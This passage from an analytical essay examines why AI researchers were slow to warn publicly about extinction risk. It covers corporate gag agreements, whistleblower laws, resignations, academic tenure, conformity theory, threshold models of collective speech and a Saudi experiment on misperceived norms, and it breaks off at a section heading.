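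Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and fell below the company's standard for publication. Two months later, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, for what it called breaches of its code of conduct and security rules.

Reuters reported that same December that Google had introduced a review of "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, according to Reuters, Google asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light. One senior manager urged researchers writing a paper on content recommendation to "strike a positive tone".

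The dispute and the reported review are relevant to AI risk, although neither concerned human extinction, because they gave every researcher at the company an idea of what might happen to them if they criticized its products. Someone who feared worse things than bias would have had little reason to expect gentler treatment. However, editing papers does not give a company control over what its scientists say in interviews, and Google let Hinton give several. Unlike Hinton, Gebru spoke first and lost her job afterwards, so her case is direct evidence of a penalty. His shows only that he preferred not to speak while he worked there.

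### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI placed its strictest condition on departing employees. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, in a passage that Futurism reproduced, that the company's exit agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to tell anyone that the agreement existed. Employees who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

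Staff at technology companies generally treat vested shares as wages already earned. At OpenAI, equity often made up most of a person's expected pay, and someone who had worked there for years could lose most of that pay by refusing to sign one document.

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in the spring of 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He put his equity at stake by refusing to give up his ability to criticise OpenAI. TIME valued the equity at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wrote online that he was not yet sure what he would say and that the thought of media attention scared him a bit. He added that he still owed the company the confidentiality he had promised on joining, so he was only partly free to speak.

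His refusal to sign is rare evidence of how much an employee valued the right to criticise OpenAI, which was worth at least $2 million to him. A colleague with the same shares who signed either valued that right less or could not afford to give up the money. Signing does not show how worried the colleague was.

Altman responded within days of the Vox report. He said, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling it, but said he had not known about it and was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then obtained company documents that, according to Gizmodo, suggested he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the provision. OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity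 and told former employees that it was releasing them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where those obligations bound both sides. Outsiders could not easily check whether every former employee had received the message, because anyone who had not would still have been unable to say so.

The secrecy clause probably misled outsiders more than the ban on criticism did. If people know that a former employee has signed away her right to criticize the company, they know not to infer anything from her silence. Before May 2024, most people did not know this, and they could reasonably conclude from a string of quiet departures from OpenAI that those who had seen the technology up close were content. A contract can thus produce pluralistic ignorance even when no one is timid.

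William Saunders's case gives limited evidence of how much the agreement mattered. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling very capable AI systems and resigned in February 2024. When people asked him why, he answered "no comment". In June, after OpenAI had announced the release from the agreement, he signed a public warning under his own name. He had already left the company both times, so leaving cannot by itself explain the difference. The end of the agreement is a plausible explanation, but so are the publicity in May and the fact that others signed with him.

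### The Right to Warn letter

Saunders's June warning was *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published on 4 June 2024. They listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". They argued that companies knew much about these risks that the public did not, and had only weak obligations to share it. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help much, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried them involved no illegal act.

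They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would support open criticism and let current and former employees take their concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, provided that they protected trade secrets.
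4. It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Once a proper anonymous channel existed, employees would be expected to try it first.

Seven people signed by name and six anonymously. Of the eight former employees, six gave their names. Of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did, and the other four all worked at OpenAI. Everyone on the list had endorsed the same text, so a difference in belief cannot easily explain why some hid their names. But the numbers are tiny. If chance alone had decided which seven people gave their names, one or none of the five current employees would have done so about 9 per cent of the time.

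Two former OpenAI employees also stayed anonymous, so leaving had apparently not made it safe for them to speak openly. They may have feared for their remaining shares, their next job or their friendships, but the list doesn't include their reasons. Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and none of them worked for an AI company at the time.

### What the law protects

Legislators have since met some of these demands. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, took effect at the start of 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Employees may report to the state's attorney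 general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate, and no contract may forbid such a report. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

The act covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who trains models may well fall outside it. It also protects only reports to particular recipients, and does not protect an employee who publishes her fears on social media. California has enacted much of the principle on anonymous channels but little of the one on open criticism.

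A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no existing law had been broken. Employees could not sign these rights away. Neither chamber of Congress had passed the bill by the end of 2025.

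Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 EU whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The directive covers former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and it sometimes protects people who go to the press, for instance when they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and the Commission gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the directive would protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects only reports of breaches, a limitation that the Right to Warn signatories complained of. This limitation matters less here because the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to do so is a breach.

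Federal law may override American state AI laws. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. In his reading, it would override most of the main AI laws of California, Illinois and New York. The bill's final wording would determine whether California's whistleblower protections survived.

These laws cannot explain the 2023 wave because they came after it. They would not have made much difference to it either, because whistleblower laws exist to protect people who disclose evidence about an employer's conduct, and a researcher who says that AI may cause human extinction is usually giving an opinion about the future.

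### Resignations since 2024

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that by August nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left over several months. Jan Leike, one of the best known, said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Many others left without a public explanation. In January 2025 Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left in late 2024, wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him. That spring a group of former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring. They argued, Fortune reported, that taking control of the technology away from the founding nonprofit would betray its charitable purpose.

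Researchers then left other companies too. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a statement that the world was in "peril". In July an alignment researcher resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's agreement with the Pentagon, which he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he had first objected internally, gathering more than 250 colleagues behind a petition and sending the laboratory's leaders a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

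Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached a far larger audience. Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage in building a language model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. In the following week, several chief executives called for a slowdown, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk.

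Coxon was leaving the AI industry altogether, but he disclosed no misconduct. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared what the pressure to win would lead companies to do later. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

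Unlike Kokotajlo, who risked property he already owned, Coxon gave up shares that had not yet vested. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and its shares begin to vest after six. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, so keeping quiet for another two months could have paid well. In answer to those who suspect AI employees of advertising, Coxon said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value because he had left before anything vested.

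Coxon also wrote that many of the industry's executives and senior researchers chose their words for journalists so as "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes the passage. Hendrycks had said something similar in 2023. Coxon's account is better evidence because he had worked at both companies, but he gave no names or numbers either, and he described people softening their language more than hiding a belief.

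Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, two of Coxon's former colleagues, voiced their concern plainly while still working for Anthropic. Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was doing what it could, but that it still had no plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence". Marks, who leads another safety team there, stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity and added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development.

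### Whether the job had kept them quiet

It is tempting to infer from all this that employees are worried and silent, and that leaving sets them free. The sequence "left, then spoke" supports that inference only for some people. Suppose that speaking is worth $B$ to a worried employee. It would harm her by $C_{\text{in}}$ if she spoke while employed and by $C_{\text{out}}$ if she spoke after leaving. Leaving itself costs her $L$, which covers salary, unvested shares and work she enjoys. If she would rather go anyway, $L$ is negative. Counting silence in the job as zero, her two ways of speaking are worth

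$$\text{speak and stay: } B-C_{\text{in}} \qquad\qquad \text{leave and speak: } B-C_{\text{out}}-L.$$

Take $B=3$, $C_{\text{in}}=5$ and $C_{\text{out}}=1$. If she loses 4 by leaving, speaking is worth $-2$ whether she stays or resigns, so she stays silent. If she loses only 1 by leaving, resigning and speaking is worth 1, so she does both. Her resignation then does reveal a restraint on speaking as an employee, because if $C_{\text{in}}$ were 1, she would have done better to speak and keep her job.

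Now suppose that she is about to retire, so that $L=-2$. Leaving and speaking is worth 4 to her. Even if her employer fully tolerated criticism, with $C_{\text{in}}=1$, speaking while employed would be worth only 2, so she would still leave before speaking. An observer would therefore see the same events under a strict employer and a tolerant one. Hinton resembles this person, so his departure is weaker evidence that his employer restrained him than the headlines of May 2023 implied.

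Alarm, like age, can lower $L$. Someone who comes to believe that her work may help to kill everyone will not want to continue, so the belief that makes her want to speak also reduces $L$, perhaps below zero. Coxon's resignation fits this description. People like him may leave soon after they become alarmed, without having been silent for long. To distinguish them from people whose jobs had kept them quiet, we would need to know when their worry began, and most public resignation statements do not include that date.

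Leaving can make a warning more effective as well as safer to give. People who give up money to speak show that they mean what they say, and a resignation is more newsworthy than an opinion. Some people may therefore resign in order to be believed. Wiblin wants employees to object loudly and sometimes quit, and thinks this works partly because companies fear losing the talent they need.

Newspaper coverage adds another bias. If a hundred people leave a laboratory in a year and ten publish warnings, nearly all the coverage will be about those ten. Readers might then think people leave AI companies out of fear, although the other ninety may have left for better pay, a shorter commute or a start-up. In the exodus that Goldman described, so many safety researchers left OpenAI within a few months that boredom and ordinary ambition seem poor explanations, but most gave no public reason. Until May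 2024, the exit agreement could have been one reason for their silence.

The most direct evidence against a general gag on employees is that some have spoken publicly while still in their jobs. Hubinger was still employed at Anthropic when he said publicly that the company had no plan for its central problem. But Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes the danger most seriously, and by NDTV's count, 94 of the 335 pages in its share prospectus were warnings, including one about a threat to humanity's existence. Hubinger was therefore agreeing with his employer in stronger words, which is safer than contradicting it. He and Marks were also replying to someone who had already taken the larger risk, in a year when chief executives were asking for a slowdown. Their freedom to speak in September 2026 does not show that a junior researcher at Google had the same freedom in 2021.

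Resignation explains little of the 2023 wave of warnings. Of the most prominent people who gave warnings that year, only Hinton had just left a company. Bengio worked for a university, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement while running AI companies. Hendrycks said that some industry leaders had previously shared their concerns only in private. If he was right, investors, customers and the opinion of their peers are more likely reasons for their silence than fear of a boss, and those pressures remain when a person changes jobs.

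## Tenure, age and seniority

Tenure is supposed to let professors say unpopular things without losing their jobs. Professors such as Bengio, who had no AI company to resign from, are therefore a useful comparison group. If fear of their employers had kept AI researchers quiet, those with secure posts should have warned about AI risk years before ChatGPT.

Tenure protects academics from being dismissed for their opinions, but it is only one of the protections that a senior academic may have. Researchers near the end of their careers have little to lose, with or without tenure, because they will not need many more grants or promotions. Researchers of high standing have reputations that can survive an unpopular view. The same person often has all three protections, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters. But some researchers may lack one or more of them, such as a prominent thirty-year-old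 scientist without tenure or a tenured associate professor who is little known.

Researchers near retirement have less to lose by voicing an unpopular opinion, mostly because they have fewer working years left. If speaking out reduces a researcher's income and goodwill every year until she retires at 70, she faces 30 years of losses if she speaks at 40 and 3 years if she speaks at 67. Hinton, who was 75 when he left Google, had almost nothing of this kind to lose. But older researchers may also have more reason to avoid thinking about the risk, because someone who has spent fifty years on a technology has more to regret if it turns out to be dangerous.

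### What professors expect of tenure

In the United States, a new professor usually serves a probationary period, after which the university must grant her tenure or let her go. A 1940 statement of principles limits this period to seven years, according to the American Association of University Professors (AAUP, 2022). Many academics never reach a tenure decision. *A Primer on Academic Tenure (and Its Tenuous Future)* (Justice, 2021) reports that 45.1 per cent of American professors had tenure in 2018–19.

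In *Is tenure justified?*, Ceci, Williams and Mueller-Johnson (2006) tested whether professors believe that tenure gives them more freedom. They asked 1,004 randomly selected faculty members at top-ranked institutions how colleagues would typically respond to a series of dilemmas, such as wanting to teach a course that colleagues disliked, wanting to study a controversial topic, or learning that someone had misused grant money. They compared the answers for untenured assistant professors, tenured associate professors, and full professors, who hold the highest rank.

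Respondents expected full professors to be the boldest. They expected much less of associate professors, although tenure already protected them, and promotion to full professor predicted outspokenness better than tenure did. Answers differed little between fields, between men and women or between types of institution. Summarising the study for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, Ceci and Williams wrote that tenured associate professors resembled their juniors, and that the large change came with full professorship, usually 12 to 20 years after the doctorate (reproduced in Soltan, 2007, *Even With Tenure, Profs Pissing Their Pants*).

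*Tenure as a necessary but not sufficient requirement for academic freedom* (Ruscio and Kelly-Woessner, 2006) suggests that tenure changes so little because job security is only one of several things professors want. A professor who also hopes for promotion or an offer from another university still needs other people's good opinion. Soltan, who blogs about university life, blamed temperament instead. She thinks timid people choose an occupation that promises lifetime security. Her theory also explains why tenure changes so little, but not why respondents expected more courage from full professors, unless universities tend to promote the braver ones.

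The study measured expectations and did not follow real professors through a promotion to see whether they became more outspoken. Its dilemmas concerned teaching, research and misconduct, which are quite different from telling a newspaper that one's field may endanger humanity. Ceci, Williams and Mueller-Johnson (2007), replying to critics in *Tenure and academic freedom*, agreed that more research was needed but still concluded that tenure, as practised at leading universities, does little for academic freedom.

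The finding about rank probably carries over to AI, with some adjustment. A machine-learning professor who loses her post can often find a better-paid one in industry, so she should fear dismissal less than a historian would, but the disapproval of other researchers would follow her there. AI is also a young field. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2012, when neural networks won general acceptance, would become a full professor between 2024 and 2032 at the pace Ceci and Williams describe. Even if promotion in AI is faster, much of the generation that deep learning attracted was still in the more cautious ranks below full professor in early 2023.

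Respondents of every rank also thought that others would act more boldly than they would themselves. They cannot all have been right, and this kind of mistake would affect how researchers interpret one another's silence. Suppose 25 of a professor's 100 colleagues are worried about AI, but only five tell her so. If she assumes that four fifths of worried people speak up, she will conclude that only about six of her colleagues are worried. This error is a form of pluralistic ignorance, caused by overestimating how willing others are to speak.

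### Idiosyncrasy credit

Reputation may do more than a contract to make a person feel safe. The psychologist E. P. Hollander proposed an explanation in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958). He used the term "idiosyncrasy credit" for the good impressions a member builds up, which let her depart from the group's expectations to some extent before it punishes her. She earns credit by being good at what the group does, and also through unrelated qualities such as a pleasant manner or status elsewhere. She uses it up by behaving oddly, and when none is left, the others stop regarding her as one of them.

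Hollander added that a high-status member loses fewer credits than a marginal one for the same odd behaviour. To use invented numbers, a famous professor with 20 credits might lose one by warning of human extinction, while a student with three might lose two. The student would then have too few credits to repeat the warning, while the professor could repeat it every month for a year.

Hollander's article is theoretical and reports no experiment of its own. He drew on other psychologists' studies of small groups and on everyday examples, such as a fraternity member who grows a beard. He admitted that some of his assumptions were approximations, including that people know how much credit they have. The idea is useful for thinking about AI researchers, but nobody can measure how much credit Bengio had in 2019 or how much a warning would have used up.

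Hollander also held that leaders may break the rules that apply to ordinary members, but have less freedom to depart from what the group expects of a leader, and that the group must believe they sincerely want to belong. A founder of deep learning who says that deep learning may end in catastrophe comes close to failing that condition. The most eminent researchers may therefore have had less freedom on this subject than on others.

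Phillips (2001) describes a series of older studies in which people of middle status conformed most. Those at the top felt sure of their place, and those at the bottom felt free to defy convention. The usual explanation is that people conform when they value membership of a group but feel insecure in it. An associate professor waiting for promotion fits that description well, even though she has tenure.

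### What tenure leaves exposed

A tenured professor still has to apply for grants and submit papers, and other researchers, often anonymous, judge the proposals and papers. A reviewer who finds the idea of AI catastrophe embarrassing can call a proposal too speculative, and the applicant cannot tell whether the reviewer would have said the same about an equally speculative proposal on another subject.

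Professors of AI can also come to depend on companies. Training the largest models costs more than a university can normally afford, so an academic who wants to study them may need a company's computers, models or money. Some professors hold a second job at a company. Tenure protects a professor's post but not this support, so a company can withdraw it and leave her without the means to do her research. The company does not need to threaten her, because she can guess what might displease it.

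This dependence probably discourages criticism of a particular sponsor more than general statements about extinction, for the same reason that employment contracts do. It also doesn't explain why the three Turing laureates were so calm in the 2010s. Hinton joined Google and LeCun joined Facebook (now Meta). Bengio stayed at his university, but he sounded no more worried than they did.

A professor may also keep quiet for the sake of her students, whom her tenure does not protect. If colleagues decide she is a crank, some of that reputation may attach to students about to look for jobs. Krueger was supervising seven doctoral students at Cambridge when he gave the interview *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*.

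An employment contract cannot protect researchers from ridicule. Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, recalled that the White House press secretary could not suppress her laughter when a journalist asked at a press conference whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth.

### David Krueger's twelve years of argument

Krueger, who started the effort that became the extinction statement, had no tenure, seniority or reputation when he began arguing about the danger of AI. He arrived at the University of Montreal in 2013 as a master's student, with Bengio as one of his supervisors. In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, he says he lay low at first because he did not know how people would react to his fears. Then a labmate asked, over drinks, what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger answered that it would eat the Earth, and everyone at the table looked at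 him as if he were crazy.

Krueger stopped being discreet about his concern after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Bengio had played down the danger on Radio Canada and sent the broadcast to his research group's mailing list. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. He wrote 21 of the 66 replies in the discussion, and Bengio wrote 11. In his first message, Krueger complained that a list of research priorities from the Future of Life Institute lacked urgency, and guessed that its writers had toned it down to win wider support. If he was right, some people were already expressing less alarm in public than they felt.

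Krueger quotes that message at length, which makes it better evidence than a memory. It shows a student with almost no standing contradicting his supervisor in front of the group. Bengio argued back and did not try to silence him. But by Krueger's account, virtually everyone else he spoke to in those years mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. In the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, he writes that mockery had largely given way to polite indifference by 2016. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and then describe their own research.

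Krueger went on to finish a doctorate and become an assistant professor at Cambridge. He had no tenure there, but the act that abolished tenure for British academics appointed after November 1987 also, according to the article that Soltan reproduced, lets them express controversial views without fear for their jobs. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* now lists him as an assistant professor in Montreal. Speaking out evidently did not end his career. But his account comes from someone who persisted, and students who kept quiet or left the field for fear of ridicule have written no comparable memoirs.

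Krueger later told Canadian parliamentarians that extinction had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in AI, and that researchers "feared for their careers" if they raised it. His account supports Hendrycks's suggestion that researchers faced consequences for speaking up, but gives less support to the idea that many were secretly worried. He also told the parliamentarians that he had hoped to find experts with good reasons for their calm, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it". In April 2023, less than six weeks before the extinction statement, he was still asking in print why so many researchers dismissed the risk.

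His remarks are consistent if the taboo discouraged thought as well as speech. A student who sees people laughed at for raising a subject may never look into it. The fear of seeming to believe in conscious machines, which Krueger described to O'Brien, could have the same effect, since a scientist who thinks a question is mysticism will not study it. In that case, researchers did face a penalty for speaking, but much of its effect was to keep them ignorant of the subject, and there was less hidden concern for the events of 2023 to bring out.

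### Professors who could have spoken earlier

Stuart Russell spoke early, warning about AI risk at an AI conference in 2013, when he was a professor at Berkeley. *Diary of a Doomer* compares his reception with the attitude of the three deep-learning laureates in the same years, and the table also lists what each person did in 2023.

| Researcher | Position in the mid-2010s | Public view then | Public view in 2023 |
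|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Professor at Berkeley | Warned of the danger | Warned of the danger |
| Bengio | Professor at Montreal | Played the danger down | Warned of the danger |
| Hinton | Toronto and Google | Played the danger down | Warned of the danger |
| LeCun | New York University and Facebook | Played the danger down | Did not share the concern |
| Krueger | Student at Montreal | Warned of the danger | Warned of the danger |

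Job security alone does not explain who spoke. Russell and Bengio had similar security but behaved differently, and Krueger had the least of the five but was not the quietest. Tenure also cannot explain when Bengio spoke, because his job was as safe in 2015 as it was in 2023. His standing rose in between, but he already had the Turing Award by 2019 and did not warn of catastrophe until four years later.

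Bengio argued against concern about AI risk on the radio, then defended that position to his own students, who had little power to harm him. If this was preference falsification, he kept up the pretence through eleven emails that nobody had obliged him to write. He much more likely believed what he was saying. Krueger recalls that Bengio soon moved from calling the worry nonsense to calling it valid but not urgent, so his view had begun to change long before ChatGPT.

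Krueger suspects that the laureates also had a reason not to ask whether the success of neural networks was a bad thing. That success had finally come after decades of neglect, and the question would have spoiled the moment. If he is right, this was motivated avoidance, which tenure does nothing to prevent. His guess is plausible, but he is an opponent in the argument, and such avoidance would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary optimism of people whose work is going well.

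Even secure professors seem to worry about their colleagues' opinion, and ridicule became less likely for them too in 2023. This could support the view that the personal risk of speaking out was decisive, but ridicule should have troubled the most admired people least. In Montreal, Bengio's own opinion must have strongly influenced which ideas his students laughed at.

Russell's experience suggests that job security doesn't guarantee influence. Krueger says that the deep-learning researchers around him dismissed Russell as "GOFAI", or good old-fashioned AI, a label for the methods that machine learning had displaced. In Hollander's theory, a person has separate credit in each group, and Russell had earned his mainly among people whose methods were going out of fashion. He could speak freely without losing his job, but this would hardly have made a worried student in a deep-learning laboratory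 feel safer.

Five people are too few to settle the matter. A better test would list the signatories of the extinction statement by academic rank and date of first public warning. If career risk had held people back, the senior signatories should have spoken first.

Senior sceptics have the same protections. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about the danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and LeCun remained unconvinced in 2023. If Hinton's warning is more credible because he had little to lose, so are the views of a tenured sceptic who takes no money from AI companies. Such sceptics probably mean what they say, so fear cannot be the only reason the profession did not publicly agree about the risk.

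## How joint statements change the cost of speaking

The risk a researcher takes by warning of human extinction depends partly on how many others speak. If she is the only person in her department to give the warning, she will look eccentric, whether or not she has tenure, but if fifty colleagues give it at the same time, she will look like a member of a school of thought. An organiser can change how many people speak without changing anyone's contract or beliefs.

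### Speaking thresholds

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied people who choose between two actions when the costs and benefits of each depend on how many others choose it. Each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before her benefits from acting begin to exceed her costs. Krueger's threshold for speaking about AI risk must have been close to 0, since he argued that AI was dangerous when almost everyone he met mocked him. A researcher who is less worried or has more to lose needs more people to speak first.

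The average threshold in a group does not tell us how many of its members will speak. Macy and Evtushenko explain in *Threshold Models Revised* that Granovetter moved attention from the average level of interest in a cause to its distribution. Take ten people whose thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on through 9. The first person speaks unprompted, which is enough for the second, and so on until all ten have spoken. Now raise the second person's threshold from 1 to 2 and lower the last person's from 9 to 8. The average is still 4.5, but the first person speaks and nobody follows. An observer would see a unanimous movement in the first group and one eccentric in the second, even though the two groups are almost equally willing to speak.

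### Sixty worried researchers

A larger example, again with invented numbers, shows what a joint statement can add. Of 100 researchers, 60 are privately concerned about AI risk. One of them has a threshold of 0, and 29 have thresholds between 5 and 20. The other 30 have thresholds from 25 to 54, with one person at each number.

If researchers speak one by one, only the person with a threshold of 0 gives a warning, because the next most willing person is waiting for at least five others to do so. 1 per cent of the field then seems worried to an outsider.

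Now suppose that an organiser collects signatures privately and promises to publish them only once every signer would appear beside at least 20 others. The 30 people with thresholds of 20 or less sign. The researcher with a threshold of 25 sees the 30 published names and adds her own. The researcher with a threshold of 26 then sees 31 names and signs, and this continues until the researcher with a threshold of 54 joins 59 others, at which point all 60 have spoken without any of them changing their minds about AI.

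A small difference in the number of early signers can decide how long the list gets. If only 24 people had had thresholds of 20 or less, the list would have stopped at 24 names, because the next person needed to see 25. With 25 such people, it would have grown to 55. So even when only a few researchers give public warnings, many more may be concerned.

The promise also protects signers if the attempt fails. An organiser who finds only 15 can drop the project without revealing their names. *Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe, 2015) describes Callisto, a reporting system for sexual assault that works on the same principle. A survivor can upload evidence that the system forwards to the authorities only if someone else reports the same perpetrator, so no one has to be the sole accuser.

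The example simplifies how researchers decide to speak. Real researchers don't wait for a fixed number of others, and Hinton's signature may reassure them more than thirty from strangers. They may also doubt the organiser's promise. A researcher's threshold also falls when she becomes more worried, because speaking is then worth more to her. If GPT-4 had alarmed the 29 so much that each needed only one predecessor, all 60 would have spoken without any organiser. A change of belief can therefore start a cascade, although a cascade doesn't require one.

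### Common knowledge

A researcher deciding whether to speak needs to know who else has spoken, and she may also need to know whether her colleagues have noticed too. Chwe's 2001 book *Rational Ritual* deals with this second problem and popularised the idea of common knowledge, which he traces to the philosopher David Lewis and the sociologist Morris Friedell in 1969.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the idea with students who each arrive at a class knowing the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. Once one student mentions it to the class, everyone knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that too, and so on. The students have learnt nothing new about the instructor, but they can now all go for coffee together.

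Chwe's example is a march that millions of people would join, but only if a million others came. People go if they expect a crowd and stay home if they don't, so either expectation proves correct. To get people to go, an organiser has to make the march common knowledge, because each person needs to know that the others have heard about it and also expect a crowd. Ceremonies can create common knowledge too. Postrel, in *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, gives the example of a presidential inauguration, where the content of the ceremony matters less than all the viewers knowing that the others are watching.

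A worried AI researcher fears how reviewers, collaborators and friends will react, which depends on what they think is normal. Suppose a pollster wrote separately to every researcher in the field to say that half of them were worried. The researcher would know that worry was common, but not whether the person reviewing her grant proposal had read his letter. If the same news appeared on the front page of a national newspaper, she could assume that he had seen it and expected her to have seen it too. He would then risk looking out of touch if he treated her concern as unusual.

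Chwe cites a study by Eric Arias in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico. People who listened at home to an audio soap opera against violence towards women did not significantly change their attitudes, but attitudes did change when the community heard the same programme over the village loudspeaker or in meetings. This fits the theory, although one community is a small sample and people at a meeting may also talk to one another afterwards.

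### An experiment in Saudi Arabia

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) provides stronger evidence by testing whether people behave differently once they learn what their neighbours think. In October 2017 the researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. The average man knew 15 of the other 29 in his group. Each man answered an anonymous survey on his phone, with every other chair turned round so that nobody could read the screen next to him.

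In the survey, 87 per cent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed how many others in his session had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. About three quarters guessed too low. The researchers then showed a random half of the men a chart of the true answers. Finally, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up with a service that matches women to jobs.

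The chart raised the share of men who chose the job service from 23 to 32 per cent. The increase came from the men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. When the researchers telephoned three to five months later, 16 per cent of the men who had seen the chart reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of those who had not seen it. The sample was too small to detect a change in how many wives had such jobs.

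The researchers tested the idea again on about 300 women whom a survey company was recruiting. The women could telephone respondents from home or earn 20 per cent more by interviewing people in shopping malls. Some were first told that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18 to about 33 per cent.

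The men may not have been hiding their opinions. In another national survey, many said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men misjudged other men's opinions far more than those who discussed it often. Krueger remembers AI researchers politely changing the subject at conferences, and they could have misjudged one another in the same way. Bursztyn and colleagues also ran a list experiment to check whether men had given false answers even anonymously. It put support at 80 per cent, close to the 82 per cent who expressed it directly, so there was little sign that men had concealed their views in the survey.

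Each man saw the chart on his own phone, so the correction was not common knowledge, but it changed what he did. A person who fears his neighbours' disapproval may only need to learn that they don't disapprove. Common knowledge matters more when the neighbours are also hiding their views. A professor who privately shares a student's fear of AI may still laugh at her if he thinks the other people in the room expect it.

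The researchers did not ask the men for their own opinions again after showing them the chart, so they cannot rule out that it persuaded some opponents. But the effect was the same size among the men who already supported women's work. Nobody can make that comparison for AI researchers in 2023, because no one randomly chose which of them would see the extinction statement.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but the patterns were markedly different for questions about how that work affects families. People can evidently misjudge their peers' opinion on one question and not on a related one. AI researchers might likewise have underestimated how many colleagues feared a catastrophe while correctly judging that few wanted to stop building AI.

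### The design of the extinction statement

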